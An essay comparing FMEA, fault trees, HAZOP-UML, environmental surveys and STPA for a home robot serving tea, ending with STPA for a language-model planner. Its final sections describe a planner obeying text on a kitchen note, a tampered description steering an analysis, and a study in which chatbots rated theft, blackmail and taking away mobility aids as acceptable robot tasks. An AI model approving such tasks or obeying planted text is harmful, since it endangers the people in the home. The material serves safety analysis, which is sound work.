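Suppose the father tells the robot to leave his tea on the low table by the sofa. The gripper holds the cup with exactly 8 N, the wheels and brakes work, and the arm sets the cup down within a millimetre of its target without spilling. The three-year-old, who is playing on the rug beside the table, reaches up and pulls the cup over.

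An FMEA of the robot's parts has no row for this accident, however carefully it is done, because every row starts with a part that stops working properly, and here no part did. The hot cup is a task-level hazard, which the robot creates by what it does with objects and people while every component works as designed.

Component failures and task-level hazards also need different remedies. Ships that service wind turbines hold their position with computer-controlled thrusters and must undergo FMEA. *Development of functional safety requirements for DP driven servicing of wind turbines* (Puisa et al., 2019) describes the method as helpful for building in redundancy but not for preventing glitches in the control software. Similarly, a second force sensor would protect the tea robot against drift in the first, but it wouldn't change where the robot puts the cup.

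A fault tree does better here because it can include ordinary circumstances as well as faults. Under the top event "child scalded by tea", an AND gate could join a hot cup on a low table, a child within reach and no adult close enough to intervene. Removing any one of these would prevent the accident. However, the analyst has to think of the scald first. *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) lists a known hazard, failure or accident among the inputs to fault tree analysis.

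### Entering a wrong decision as a failure

FMEA could arguably count the planner, the software that turns an instruction into a sequence of actions, as a component and "wrong decision" as one of its failure modes. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) offers some support for this, recommending that a language model be treated as an unreliable component because it may fail to follow instructions, hallucinate or make factual errors. None of these happened with the cup. The planner interpreted the father's instruction correctly and had the right position for the table.

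The team could still fill in part of the row. The local effect is that the arm receives a valid command to put the cup on the low table, the effect on the system is a scalded child, and the severity is 9. But the team has no standard for deciding that the planner's output is wrong. The force sensor has a specification, so its reading can be compared with the true force. The planner's specification in this case is the instruction, which it carried out. As with the ISO 13482 clause on autonomous decisions, the team would first need a rule about hot drinks and small children, but the analysis was supposed to produce that rule.

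The worksheet also has no column for circumstances. The same command would be harmless if the tea were cold or the child were asleep upstairs. The team could not judge the command without knowing what the object is, how hot it is, who is in the room, what they can reach and how long the object will stay there.

Without that information, the occurrence and detection scores are guesses. A manufacturer can run a hundred force sensors for a thousand hours and count how many drift. But how often a planner makes the robot leave tea within a child's reach depends on how often a child visits and where the adults like to put their cups, so the occurrence score for one home may be useless for another. The detection score is no easier to estimate, because a test can reveal this mistake only if the tester has thought of putting a hot drink and a child in the same room.

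The team can improve the analysis by splitting "wrong decision" into specific rows, such as leaving a hot drink within a child's reach, handing the child scissors or putting medicine on a low shelf. Each row leads to a useful requirement, but the team has to think of the rows unaided, because the entry "planner" on a parts list doesn't suggest them. For the gripper, an engineer can go through the listed pads, motor and sensor and consider how each might fail.

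Process FMEA gives better prompts because its rows follow the steps of a procedure. *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis* applies it to kidney patients' move from dialysis at a centre to dialysis at home. The teams scored failures in the process and investigated any with an RPN of 100 or more. A process FMEA of the tea run would include the step "put the cup down", and someone asking how that could go wrong would probably think of putting it in the wrong place. So FMEA can cover tasks if someone has written the procedure down beforehand, but a robot that takes any instruction works out a new procedure each time.

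It would be useful to know how often FMEAs of real home robots include such entries. There appears to be no published FMEA of a complete household robot, so nobody can yet say what share of the rows would concern tasks rather than parts. The closest examples differ in what they analyse:

- *Application of an adapted FMEA framework for robot-inclusivity of built environments* examines the building in which a service robot works instead of the robot itself.
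- *Safety Issues in the Development of an Innovative Medical Parallel Robot* organises its worksheet for a surgical robot by function, and lists "wrong manipulation" as a failure mode of positioning.
- *A Failure Mode and Effects Analysis (FMEA) risk assessment template* (2026) is for collaborative robots, which work alongside people in industry.

The surgical entry seems a weak precedent for putting "wrong decision" in the worksheet. A surgical team can recognise a wrong movement because it has already decided where the instrument should go, whereas a family that says "put it on the table" has told the robot much less about what it should do.

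### FMEA compared with STPA

System-theoretic process analysis (STPA) examines the commands within a system to find when each would be unsafe, so it can identify hazards that involve no broken part. Much of the early evidence in its favour came from people who had helped to develop it. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) reports a more independent test, on a car system that warns the driver of a likely crash and brakes if the driver does not respond. One author had already analysed the system with STPA. Another, who had not seen the results, then analysed it with FMEA using the same documents.

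The FMEA found 21 hazards and the STPA 22. Sulaman and colleagues report 30 distinct hazards: 13 found by both methods, 8 by FMEA alone and 9 by STPA alone. Their matching table suggests a slightly different split, because it pairs 13 FMEA rows with only 11 STPA hazards. Two of those STPA hazards match two rows each, which leaves 11 that only STPA found. By either count, FMEA alone would have missed about a third of the 30 hazards, and STPA alone about a quarter.

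Three of the hazards missing from the FMEA involve the car braking when there is no need. The FMEA rows about the brakes cover only cases in which they fail to work properly when needed. FMEA can cover unneeded braking, since Sulaman and colleagues give false brake activation as an example of a failure mode when they explain the method, but the analyst did not include it. STPA prompts the analyst to consider commands that come too early or without good reason, which may be why the author who used STPA did include it. Because only one analyst applied each method, the study cannot separate the effect of the method from that of the person.

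Abdulkhaleq and Wagner used more people, dividing 21 students into three groups. Each group applied fault trees, FMEA and STPA, using each technique on a different system. The systems were train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system, and the groups rotated so that every technique was used on every system. Each group agreed on one list of software safety requirements per session, which gave nine lists.

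| Technique | Average share of requirements | Average share of requirement types | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | 0.23 | 0.40 | 88 minutes |
| FMEA | 0.33 | 0.63 | 94 minutes |
| STPA | 0.44 | 0.70 | 116 minutes |

The differences in the share of requirements were statistically significant. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner call that share "recall", which suggests the proportion of all existing requirements that a group found. But the three shares add up to exactly 1, so a requirement found with two techniques seems to have counted twice towards the total. If so, the shares reflect how many requirements the groups wrote with each technique but not how far their lists overlapped. STPA took longest, though groups wrote about a third more requirements with it than with FMEA, in about a quarter more time. There were only three lists per technique, all by students with little experience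 of safety analysis.

Neither study closely resembles the situation in a home. Both used systems with a fixed job, and Sulaman and colleagues found no hazards from human error with either method, perhaps because the braking system involves so little human input. They also describe an experiment by Stålhane and Sindre that is more relevant to home robots. It compared FMEA with misuse cases, which describe how people might use a system in harmful ways. Misuse cases worked better than FMEA for failures in the interaction with users, but worse for failures inside the system.

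## Guide-word analysis of human–robot interaction with HAZOP

A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) starts from the intended operation rather than from parts that can break, as FMEA does. Analysts combine each step of the operation with each of a short list of guide words, such as "no", "more" and "late". Each combination suggests a deviation, and the analysts decide whether it could occur and whether it could hurt anyone. For example, when they combine "late" with "the robot lets go of the cup", they consider the grandmother tugging at a cup that the gripper still holds.

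### From pipes to people

Dogramadzi, Giannaccini and colleagues explain in *Environmental Hazard Analysis* (2014) that HAZOP comes from the chemical industry. Engineers there applied its guide words to whatever flowed through the plant, so "more" with temperature meant overheating and "reverse" with flow meant liquid running backwards. The HAZOP standard, IEC 61882, has eleven generic guide words: no, more, less, as well as, part of, reverse, other than, early, late, before and after.

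Data also flows between the parts of a computer system, so software engineers could adapt the method. The British Defence Standard 00-58 kept the guide words but changed the guidance on using them. SHARD, the University of York's variant, uses omission, commission, early, late, coarse and subtle instead, a set based on a survey of software failures. A coarse error is an illegal value, such as a command to put the cup down three metres above the floor. A subtle error is a legal but wrong value, such as a position on the wrong table.

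Seward, Bradley and Margrave (1994), in *Hazard Analysis Techniques for Mobile Construction Robots*, reviewed HAZOP, fault trees and a form of FMEA, and described shortcomings in all three. A chemical plant has drawings that show every pipe, but there is no such drawing of the interaction between a home robot and a woman in an armchair, so analysts have to make one before they can use HAZOP.

### Describing the interaction

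*Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML* (Guiochet, 2016) describes the interaction using the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard set of diagrams from software engineering. Analysts draw three kinds of diagram.

A use case describes one thing a person wants from the robot and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. For "serve tea to the grandmother", she must be awake and seated beforehand, nobody else may be within reach of the cup during the handover, and afterwards she must have the cup and the robot must have folded its arm. A sequence diagram shows, in order, the messages between the people and the robot, which can be spoken sentences, electronic commands or physical actions. A state machine shows the robot's modes, such as driving or offering a cup, and the events that switch it between them.

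The analysts then apply the guide words to every condition and message. For the condition that the grandmother is awake, "no" means the robot never checks, and "other than" means it checks and gets the answer wrong. A message can deviate in its order, timing, sender, receiver or any quantities it contains. The analysts drop combinations that make no sense and give each of the others a worksheet row listing the deviation, its effect, the severity, possible causes and a recommendation.

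Suppose the robot parks beside the armchair, lifts the cup out of its carrier and holds it out. The grandmother takes hold of it, and the robot lets go. A worksheet for the message "hand over the cup" might look like this.

| Guide word | Deviation | Effect | Severity | Possible cause | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | The robot never lets go | She tugs the cup free and splashes herself | Serious | Her grip is too weak for the robot to notice | Put the cup back after a fixed time |
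| Early | The robot lets go before she is holding the cup's weight | The cup drops into her lap | Serious | Her fingers brush the cup | Wait until she carries most of the weight |
| Late | The robot holds on after she has taken the weight | The cup jerks when the gripper opens | Serious | Slow processing | Let go promptly and let the arm follow her hand |
| More | The arm reaches too far | The cup presses against her and tips | Serious | She leans forward | Keep a minimum distance |
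| Other than | Someone else takes the cup | The child scalds herself | Serious | The child gets there first | Put a lid on the cup |

"More" can also apply to the tea itself, meaning a hotter drink or a fuller cup, much as it would mean a higher temperature or level in a chemical plant's tank.

The recommendations need figures. A full cup weighs about 3.9 N, so the robot could wait to let go until the load on its gripper falls below 0.8 N, when the grandmother is carrying about four-fifths of the weight. The load sensor has to be fairly accurate. The FMEA tolerated a 2 N error in the opposite direction for grip force, but if the load sensor read 2 N too low, the robot would let go while still carrying 2.8 N, nearly three-quarters of the cup's weight.

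The rows for "early" and "late" conflict, because waiting longer to be sure that she has the cup makes her more likely to start pulling. If she pulls sideways with 2 N and the gripper suddenly opens, the 0.4 kg cup accelerates at 5 m/s². That is four times the limit of about 1.2 m/s² calculated earlier for sudden movement of an open cup. To stay within this limit, the arm has to give way before her pull exceeds about 0.5 N.

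The "other than" row is particularly useful because it describes an accident in which every part works. If the child puts both hands under the cup and lifts, she takes the weight off the gripper just as her grandmother would, so the rule against letting go early no longer stops the robot from releasing the cup. The carrier offers no protection either, since the cup has already left it.

The robot could put the cup back whenever the child approaches, but doing so gently might take four seconds. A child walking at 1 m/s covers 4 m in that time and can reach another half a metre, so the robot would need 4.5 m of clear floor around it. A lid is more practical and also makes the other four deviations less harmful, though the grandmother may prefer an open cup.

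> The robot shall hand over drinks only in a lidded cup that meets the carrier's leak limit when lying on its side. The robot shall release the cup within 0.2 seconds once the load on its gripper has stayed below 0.8 N for 0.3 seconds. It shall measure this load to within 0.3 N. While it holds the cup, its arm shall give way to any sideways pull above 0.5 N. It shall keep the cup at least 25 cm from the recipient's body, and shall return the cup to the carrier if nobody takes it within 20 seconds.

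Returning the cup adds a message to the diagram, so the analysts have to apply the guide words again. For example, "early" now describes a robot that starts to pull the cup away just as the grandmother grasps it.

### HAZOP-UML on three robots

*A UML-based method for risk analysis of human-robot interactions* describes an earlier version of the method for use cases and sequence diagrams, and its application to a mobile robot with an arm and a robot that helps people walk. Guiochet's 2016 paper covers three research projects:

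- **PHRIENDS** used a wheeled robot with one arm that picked up objects and moved them around among people, which makes it the closest of the three to the tea robot. Dogramadzi and colleagues call its hazard analysis the largest for a personal robot that they found in the literature.
- **MIRAS**, which ran from 2009 to 2013, developed a robot that helps people stand up from a chair and supports them as they walk.
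- **SAPHARI**, from 2011 to 2015, studied safe physical interaction between people and robots.

The amount of work depends largely on the size of the diagrams. Guiochet's text gives a range of 91 to 122 messages, although his table lists only 52 for MIRAS. Applying each of the eleven generic guide words once to every message would produce 572 combinations for 52 messages and 1,342 for 122. At two minutes per combination, the meetings would take about 19 and 45 hours. The actual time depends on how quickly the team can discard meaningless combinations and how many attributes of each message it considers, and the conditions in the use cases add further work. Still, a few working weeks seems a modest amount of work for a product that a manufacturer will sell in large numbers.

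*Model-Based Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interactions*, which covers the MIRAS robot, argues for a systematic method on the grounds that designers have difficulty foreseeing everything such a system might do, because its surroundings and users vary. The guide words make analysts consider deviations they might otherwise skip, but only for events already in the diagrams.

MIRAS illustrates the limitation. In its automatic mode, a seated person can call the robot, which drives over from wherever it is parked. A toy on the floor or another person in the way could be a serious hazard. Dogramadzi and colleagues reviewed an earlier publication of the MIRAS results and found that it listed no hazards involving things in the room unrelated to the robot's task. They made the same criticism of a HAZOP study of a therapeutic robot for disabled children.

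The tea worksheet avoids this problem only because the example included a visiting child from the start. An analyst whose diagram showed only a robot and a grandmother might have read "other than" as the wrong adult, or as the grandmother receiving somebody else's cup. According to the University of York's *1.1 Identifying hazards*, the experience of the person leading the analysis has a significant effect, and studying only the technology and its main task gives a very different picture from studying the wider setting as well.

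HAZOP-UML also does little to help analysts find hazards that do not depend on the interaction. Examining the messages in the handover would not lead them to the live contacts on the charging dock, so a manufacturer still needs the hazard list in ISO 13482.

The French research laboratory LAAS reports that the method has been adopted in industry, for example by the French company STERELA, although the laboratory no longer supports the accompanying software tool. *EHAZOP* (Menon, Rainer and colleagues, 2024) applies guide words to ethical harms such as loss of privacy. It was tried on a home robot with five participants, all of whom were the paper's own authors.

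### Surveying the room instead of the task

Dogramadzi and colleagues based their criticism on their own experiment. Between April and June 2011, they met six times to analyse a robot waiter that takes an order, fetches a drink and delivers it. They broke this job into tasks and applied the SHARD guide words to each. The work was so slow that they covered only part of the design.

The sessions produced useful requirements, such as proximity sensors around the arm to prevent it from hitting the table and a gripper in which a cup cannot spin. But the researchers noticed that their discussions kept drifting from the guide words to the robot's surroundings. If the robot crosses a room too fast, it can knock over a chair or seriously injure a child. The guide words helped them identify the excessive speed but not what the robot might hit.

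The team's assumptions show another way an analysis can miss a hazard. They assumed that every drink would come in a lidded cup or a bottle, and that the robot would need no special behaviour for hot drinks. These simplifications are reasonable for a first study, and the lid is a good safety measure. But treating all drinks alike removes much of the reason to ask what happens when a drink is hot, and applying the guide words cannot make up for that omission. A manufacturer who makes such assumptions has to turn them into requirements or check that they hold in real homes.

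The researchers distinguish between mission tasks, which the robot performs to do its job, and non-mission tasks, which let it cope with everything else in its environment. Delivering the drink is a mission task, and getting past a cat on the way is a non-mission task. They suspect that non-mission tasks make up most of what an autonomous robot has to do.

Their proposed method, environmental survey hazard analysis, therefore begins with the place where the robot will work. The analysts go through three categories:

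- Environmental features include areas such as rooms, floor surfaces, fixed features such as doors, and conditions such as light and temperature.
- Obstacles and simple objects include everything without a purpose of its own. The analysts sort them by shape into points, lines, surfaces and volumes, and sort volumes by whether they move or can be moved.
- Agents are people, animals, other robots and automatic machines.

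For each item, the analysts record how the robot should interact with it, how that interaction could go wrong, the consequences and possible safety measures. Failures include no interaction, too little and too much. The classification is meant to be logically complete, since every object has some shape and either moves or does not. However, the analysts must still think of the actual objects in each category and could miss some.

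In a survey of the family's living room, the team would list the three-year-old as an agent and so consider her pulling on the robot. Suppose the robot has a mass of 30 kg, its wheels are 40 cm apart and its weight is centred between them. It then resists tipping sideways with a moment of about 59 newton-metres (30 × 9.8 × 0.2), so a sideways pull of about 74 N at a height of 80 cm would tip it over. That is half the weight of a 15 kg child, who could easily pull that hard by leaning back.

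> The robot shall stay upright when a sideways pull of 110 N acts on any part that a child can grip.

The manufacturer could meet this requirement by keeping every handhold within 53 cm of the floor, or by setting the wheels about 60 cm apart if the highest handhold stays at 80 cm. The handover diagram might never have led to this requirement, because nobody in it pulls on the robot.

### How the survey performed

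Dogramadzi and colleagues tried the method on three robots. At a workshop in September 2011, four people who had not developed it applied it to the robot waiter for less than two hours. They identified hazards including slippery floors, broken glass and doorsteps, and proposed many safety measures. They needed help from the researchers to complete the worksheet, and left the column for details of interaction failures mostly unused.

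Another group at the workshop, with no previous training in hazard analysis, analysed a search-and-rescue robot. They reported that the method made them consider issues they might have missed. They found it harder to judge whether they had identified the right hazards, because neither they nor the researchers had enough experience of rescue work. Hazards in a home are easier to judge, since most people know what a home contains.

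In the most extensive trial, a master's student in 2012 studied a robot that guides elderly people around a care home. The student's list included spilt marbles, thick carpets, walking sticks, pets, things falling off tables, and children who play with the robot. The student compiled it by brainstorming rather than by visiting a care home, and Dogramadzi and colleagues accept that a commercial product would need an on-site survey.

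Some of the resulting measures also needed an expert's review. The worksheet for stairs lists a warning sign as an inherently safe design measure, although under ISO 12100 it is only information for use. It also suggests building a care home without stairs, which would work, but the robot's manufacturer can seldom make that decision.

These trials provide only qualitative evidence that the survey improves on ordinary preliminary hazard analysis. The researchers analysed the waiter in both ways and describe how the discussions differed, but they do not count the hazards each method found or missed. A count would have been hard to interpret, because different people did the two analyses, spent different amounts of time on them and finished neither. The main argument for the survey is that it covers things a task description leaves out, and the trials support that. Harper and Caleb-Solly have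 since developed the method further.

The survey can miss hazards from objects that the robot handles. It classifies objects by their shape and whether they move, so a cup of hot tea falls into the same category as a footstool. Each row of the worksheet also covers the robot's interaction with only one person or object. A child and the cup would have separate rows, and the analysts would have to notice for themselves that the cup is dangerous to the child. A team could add columns for temperature, sharpness and toxicity, and then consider who could reach each object after the robot has moved it.

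### When there is no script

Guide words work well when someone has written down who does what, in what order and with which object. They reliably lead analysts to consider steps that the robot leaves out, performs at the wrong time, overdoes or directs at the wrong person. Many of these deviations can happen without a component failing, so HAZOP can find hazards that a component FMEA would miss.

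HAZOP guide words describe deviations from intended behavior, but the robot did what was intended when it put the father's tea on the low table. For the placing step, "no" would mean that the robot kept the cup, and "other than" would mean that it chose a different table, which might have been safer. None of the guide words for that step describes the dangerous outcome. The analysts could find it through the use case only if they had already included the condition that no small child may be within reach of a hot drink. Applying "no" to that condition would then lead them to consider a robot that never checks whether a child is nearby.

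An open instruction also leaves the analysts without a script, because the planner composes the sequence of actions after they have finished. A manufacturer can partly solve this problem by analysing skills instead of whole tasks. Handing over a cup follows much the same sequence as handing over a book, and the same rules for letting go could apply to both, with values suited to each. Ten skills with five messages each and eleven guide words would give 550 combinations, about as many as the same calculation gives for MIRAS.

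A general handover is harder to analyze because it has no fixed object or recipient. In the tea script, the recipient was the grandmother, so the guide word "other than" identified handing the tea to the child as a deviation. If the script is only "hand an object to a person", the child is an acceptable recipient and scissors are an acceptable object. Analyzing 100 household objects and four kinds of recipient would increase the 550 combinations to 220,000 and still omit any object not on the list.

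Dogramadzi and colleagues similarly expect the environmental survey to work for simple robots with a few tasks in predictable places, but think doing it by hand becomes too expensive as tasks and environments multiply. A more capable robot would have to recognise new hazards itself while it operates.

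## STPA for a home robot directed by a language model

In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the analyst looks for circumstances in which even an intended command would lead to harm. The analyst can therefore describe the danger of the father's tea on the low table, which HAZOP guide words could not capture because the robot put the tea exactly where he had asked.

STPA treats accidents as failures of control rather than failures of parts. Leveson and Thomas (2018) illustrate this with the Mars Polar Lander, whose software had to shut down the descent engines at touchdown. Sensors on the landing legs detected touchdown, but they also gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers could have expected those signals, yet the software requirements did not mention them. The software treated one as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although nothing on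 the spacecraft had broken.

### Losses and hazards

STPA begins with the losses that the people involved want to avoid. These can involve anything they value, so a family can include broken dishes, an injured cat or leaked video from a bedroom, all of which fall outside ISO 12100. For the tea robot, the losses might be injury to a person (L-1), damage to belongings or pets (L-2), exposure of private information (L-3) and a job left undone (L-4).

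The analyst then describes the hazards. Under ISO 12100, the hot tea is itself a hazard, but Leveson and Thomas define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case environmental conditions. Designers have some control over the system but little or none over its environment. Engineers at a nuclear power plant, for example, can prevent a release of radioactive material but cannot choose the wind direction. Similarly, the designer of a home robot has little or no control over where a visiting child goes. Hot tea left unattended on a low table is therefore a hazard even while the child is asleep upstairs, because she could wake up and come down.

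A hazard also has to be a state that the system never needs to be in. Aircraft have to fly, so "aircraft in flight" does not count, and neither does "robot carrying hot tea". Leveson and Thomas advise analysts to avoid the word "unsafe" in a hazard, since it hides the condition they need to spell out, and to list no more than about seven to ten. Four hazards cover most of what could go wrong with the tea:

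- H-1: The robot leaves a hot, sharp or poisonous object within a small child's reach with no adult beside it (L-1).
- H-2: The robot or its load hits a person, a pet or the furniture (L-1, L-2).
- H-3: The robot deprives someone of a thing they depend on, such as medicine or a walking frame (L-1, L-4).
- H-4: The robot drops or spills what it is holding (L-1, L-2).

Reversing each hazard gives a constraint on the whole system, such as "the robot must not leave a hot, sharp or poisonous object within a small child's reach with no adult beside it". A constraint can also cover what must happen if the hazard occurs anyway. For example, a robot that detects unattended tea on a low table could be required to remove it or call an adult.

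### The control structure

Next, the analyst draws the system as a set of controllers. Each controller gives commands, receives feedback and has a process model, the information it uses to choose its next command. Leveson and Thomas arrange the controllers vertically, with commands running down the diagram and feedback running up. The tea robot has four controllers, with the home and everything in it at the bottom of the diagram.

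| Controller | Commands it gives | Feedback it receives | What its process model should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resident | Instructions in ordinary language | The robot's spoken replies and whatever the resident can see | What the robot is doing and what it can do |
| Planner (a language model) | Skills, such as place(cup, low table) | A text description of the scene, and "done" or "failed" from each skill | Where objects and people are, and which objects could hurt whom |
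| Skill | Target positions and grip force | Positions of the arm and cup, load on the gripper | Whether the gripper holds the cup and where the table is |
| Motion controller | Motor power and braking | Wheel speed, joint angles, distance to people and obstacles | The robot's speed and what it might hit |

When the father asks for his tea on the low table, the planner commands three skills: pick up the cup, drive to the living room and place(cup, low table). The place skill calculates where the gripper has to go, and the motion controller moves the arm.

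Leveson and Thomas derive the feedback each controller needs from its responsibilities. An aircraft's brake controller has to pulse the brakes in a skid, so it needs the wheel speeds to detect skids. By the same reasoning, a planner responsible for preventing H-1 would need a temperature reading from the gripper to know whether the cup is hot, reports of people in the room to know who is nearby, and the height of each surface to know what a child could reach.

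The structure in the table does not guarantee any of this. The motion controller detects the child so that the robot can avoid hitting her, but it has no information about the tea. The planner knows about the tea but may never receive the detection. The analyst can therefore write a requirement before examining a single command:

> The motion controller shall report every person it detects to the planner within 0.5 seconds.

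Leveson and Thomas note that a control structure does not usually capture physical relationships such as the distance between things. This limitation matters more in a home than in an aircraft's brakes, because H-1 depends on the distance between a cup and a child. The child also has no separate place in the diagram, because she does not control anything, so the analyst has to include her in the hazards and in the context of each command.

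### Four ways for place(cup, location) to be unsafe

In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A control action can be unsafe when the controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or stops it too soon or continues it too long. Whether any of these is dangerous depends on the context, so every entry has to state the context.

| How the command is unsafe | Command and context | Hazard | Constraint |
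|---|---|---|---|
| Given | The planner commands place(cup, low table) when the cup holds hot tea and no adult is beside the table. | H-1 | The planner must not have a drink put within a small child's reach unless an adult is beside it. |
| Not given | The planner does not command place(cup, carrier) when the robot is standing with the tea in its gripper, waiting for an answer from the father, who has left the room. | H-4 | The planner must have the drink returned to the carrier after five seconds without an answer. |
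| Too early, too late or out of order | The planner commands place(cup, low table) before the robot has looked at the table, and the cup comes down on the edge of a magazine. | H-4 | The planner must not command place until the robot has found a clear, level area at least 15 cm across. |
| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The planner cancels place(cup, low table) while the gripper is opening, because the father has called the robot, and the retreating arm drags the cup over. | H-4 | Once the gripper starts to open, the planner must not cancel place until the arm is 10 cm clear of the cup. |

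This table is an illustration for the example household and does not come from an analysis of a real robot. A full analysis would treat every command in the control structure the same way, including those from the resident and the motion controller.

The "given" row includes the accident that was missing from the FMEA of the robot's parts. The analyst still has to think of the adult's absence, but the table at least prompts the analyst to look for circumstances in which a correctly executed command would hurt someone.

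The constraint in that row needs figures. A three-year-old about 95 cm tall can reach a little over 1.1 m upwards, so a kitchen worktop 90 cm high is out of her reach only towards the back. Allowing half a metre for her arm gives this requirement:

> The robot shall not put a drink down less than 90 cm above the floor or within 50 cm of the edge of a surface, unless it detects an adult within 1 m of the drink as it lets go. If it cannot meet this requirement, it shall return the drink to the carrier.

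On a worktop 60 cm deep, a cup 8 cm across just fits between the 50 cm line and the wall. The father can still have his tea on the low table if he is sitting next to it. However, the rule does not protect the child if the father walks away a minute later, or if the child pushes a chair up to the worktop.

### Two loss scenarios

The last step is to explain how an unsafe command could arise. Leveson and Thomas call these explanations loss scenarios. The causes can include missing feedback, a mistaken process model, poor requirements or a broken part. Loss scenarios also cover safe commands that the system carries out badly.

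**The planner's information about the room is out of date.** The father asks for his tea from the sofa while the child is asleep upstairs. The planner receives an accurate description of the living room and plans the whole job. The robot drives 9 m from the kitchen at 0.3 m/s, which takes 30 seconds. Meanwhile the doorbell rings, the father leaves to answer it, and the child wakes and comes downstairs. At 1 m/s she can walk 30 m in that time, enough to reach any room in most homes.

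The motion controller detects her and steers around her. The planner has finished planning and receives only "done" from each skill, so the robot puts the tea on the table as planned. The information that would have prevented the accident was inside the robot but did not reach the part that needed it. Reporting people to the planner helps only if the planner reconsiders its plan, so a safer requirement places the check as late as possible:

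> The robot shall check for the adult with its own sensors no more than one second before it releases a drink, whatever the planner's description of the room contains.

**The instruction was ambiguous.** The father, now in the kitchen, tells the robot to leave his tea "on the side". In British usage this often means the worktop, but the planner chooses a side table in the living room, which is 50 cm high. The grandmother is asleep in the armchair beside it. The robot detects an adult within 1 m of the cup and lets go. The planner's description of the room is complete and up to date, and the robot meets the requirement about adults, but the only adult nearby does not know the tea is there.

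This scenario exposes a gap in the earlier requirement, which treats any adult as a supervisor. The analyst could add:

> If an instruction fits several locations, the robot shall choose one out of a small child's reach, if there is one. Before putting a drink within a child's reach, the robot shall say where it will put the drink and wait for an adult beside that location to answer. If nobody answers within five seconds, the robot shall return the drink to the carrier.

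The new rule has a price, since a robot that has to put tea beside the grandmother will wake her up to ask.

### When the controller is a language model

The brake controller in Leveson and Thomas's example relies on a few facts, such as whether the aircraft has landed. Engineers can find each of these in the software and test what happens when it is wrong. A language model has no comparable list of facts for them to inspect. An engineer can ask it whether a child is in the room, but the reply is also generated text and may not reflect what led the model to issue its command.

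SayCan, an early method for choosing a robot's actions with a language model, shows how little of the process model may be explicit. As Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, explain, it selects the action with the highest value of

*p*(action | instruction) × *p*(success | action, state)

The language model supplies the first factor, which estimates how well the action serves the instruction. The second is the probability that the robot can complete the action from its current state. Suppose the first factor is 0.6 for the low table and 0.1 for the worktop, and the second is 0.95 for both. The products are 0.57 and 0.095, so the robot puts the tea on the low table. Neither factor measures danger, so the child can affect the choice only if the prompt mentions her and the model gives the low table a lower value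 as a result.

A designer can partly solve this problem by keeping the process model outside the language model. The robot could maintain a record of people and objects and when it last saw each one. The planner would read this record, and ordinary software could check each command against it before the robot moves. Engineers can then test the record and the check as they would test a brake controller, even though the planner remains opaque.

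The set of commands is also open-ended, because although the robot may have only ten skills, its "place" skill accepts any object and any location. With 100 objects and 20 locations, that skill alone has 2,000 versions, and checking each for the four ways a command can be unsafe would take 8,000 table rows. Leveson and Thomas recommend working with broad categories first. Five classes of object (hot, sharp, poisonous, heavy and harmless) and three kinds of location would reduce the table to 60 rows. However, the robot, rather than the analyst, would then have to classify each object during use, and it could make mistakes. For example, it would probably misclassify dishwasher tablets stored in a sweet jar.

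The planner's feedback can also leave out a hazard without indicating that anything is missing. A switch on an aircraft's wheels shows whether they are carrying weight, but a scene description such as "a man on a sofa, a low table, toys on a rug" does not show whether a child is behind the sofa or whether the robot has looked there at all. The analyst should therefore treat an omission from the description as missing feedback, and could require the robot to list the parts of the room it has not seen.

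Descriptions can also contain words that should not affect the planner's decisions. Azeem and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 how much a manufacturing robot should trust the people it worked with, and the model gave low trust to people described only as blind or paralysed. A home robot's planner could treat the grandmother differently because its description of her mentions a wheelchair.

A second language model added as a checker still depends on descriptions. In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026), a language model examines each instruction before planning starts. It receives a scene description, the robot's capabilities and a user profile with details such as age group and mobility, and looks for four kinds of hazard at the levels of task, environment and user. The profile could help protect the grandmother, but if the scene description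 omits a child who is not the user, the hazard report could omit the child too.

A checker is also a controller, so the analysis should include its actions. Hong and colleagues give an example of an unsafe control action in which output validation suppresses correct answers. In the home, a filter might create H-3 by stopping the robot from bringing the grandmother her tablets because they are poisonous to children.

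*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to a software tool for hazard analysis whose control structure contains a language model. The hazards include outputs that come from different versions of the model without warning, and a tampered description that steers the analysis. A home robot could have similar problems if a supplier updates the planner after the manufacturer has finished its STPA, or if the planner treats the text of a kitchen note as an instruction.

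### Tests of language models as robot controllers

Azeem and colleagues tested whether language models would approve harmful tasks for a robot. They used four chatbots available in December 2023: ChatGPT with GPT-3.5, Microsoft's Copilot with GPT-4, Google's Gemini, and HuggingChat with Meta's Llama 2. They told each model that it controlled a robot with arms, could speak to people and would receive accurate text descriptions of what the robot's cameras saw, then asked it to rate a list of tasks.

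The list mixed ordinary tasks, such as making coffee and washing dishes, with 31 harmful ones, including theft, blackmail and taking away people's mobility aids. The researchers classed four of the harmful tasks, such as identifying criminals by their appearance, as impossible to do properly. Each chatbot rated the tasks once for difficulty alone and once for both difficulty and acceptability.

| Failure | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | HuggingChat |
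|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rated a harmful task acceptable | 8 | 1 | 3 | 10 |
| Rated a harmful task feasible | 17 | 4 | 7 | 13 |
| Rated an impossible task feasible | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The bottom row combines both versions of the prompt, so its maximum is eight. Azeem and colleagues considered a model unsafe if it failed even once, and all four models failed in every category.

The acceptability figures are the most relevant to a planner. A "feasible" rating for poisoning someone may only be a correct judgment of what a robot could physically do, although the researchers count it as a form of approval. Asking about acceptability also reduced errors from roughly a fifth of all tasks to an eighth, counting both harmful tasks the models accepted and ordinary tasks they rejected.

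The only harmful task that all four chatbots accepted was moving a mobility aid away from its user without permission. In the example household, the command could be place(walking frame, corner), which is ordinary for a robot that has to tidy the living room. It would leave the grandmother unable to get up safely (H-3). The command has the same form as place(cup, low table), and both are dangerous only because of who is in the room.

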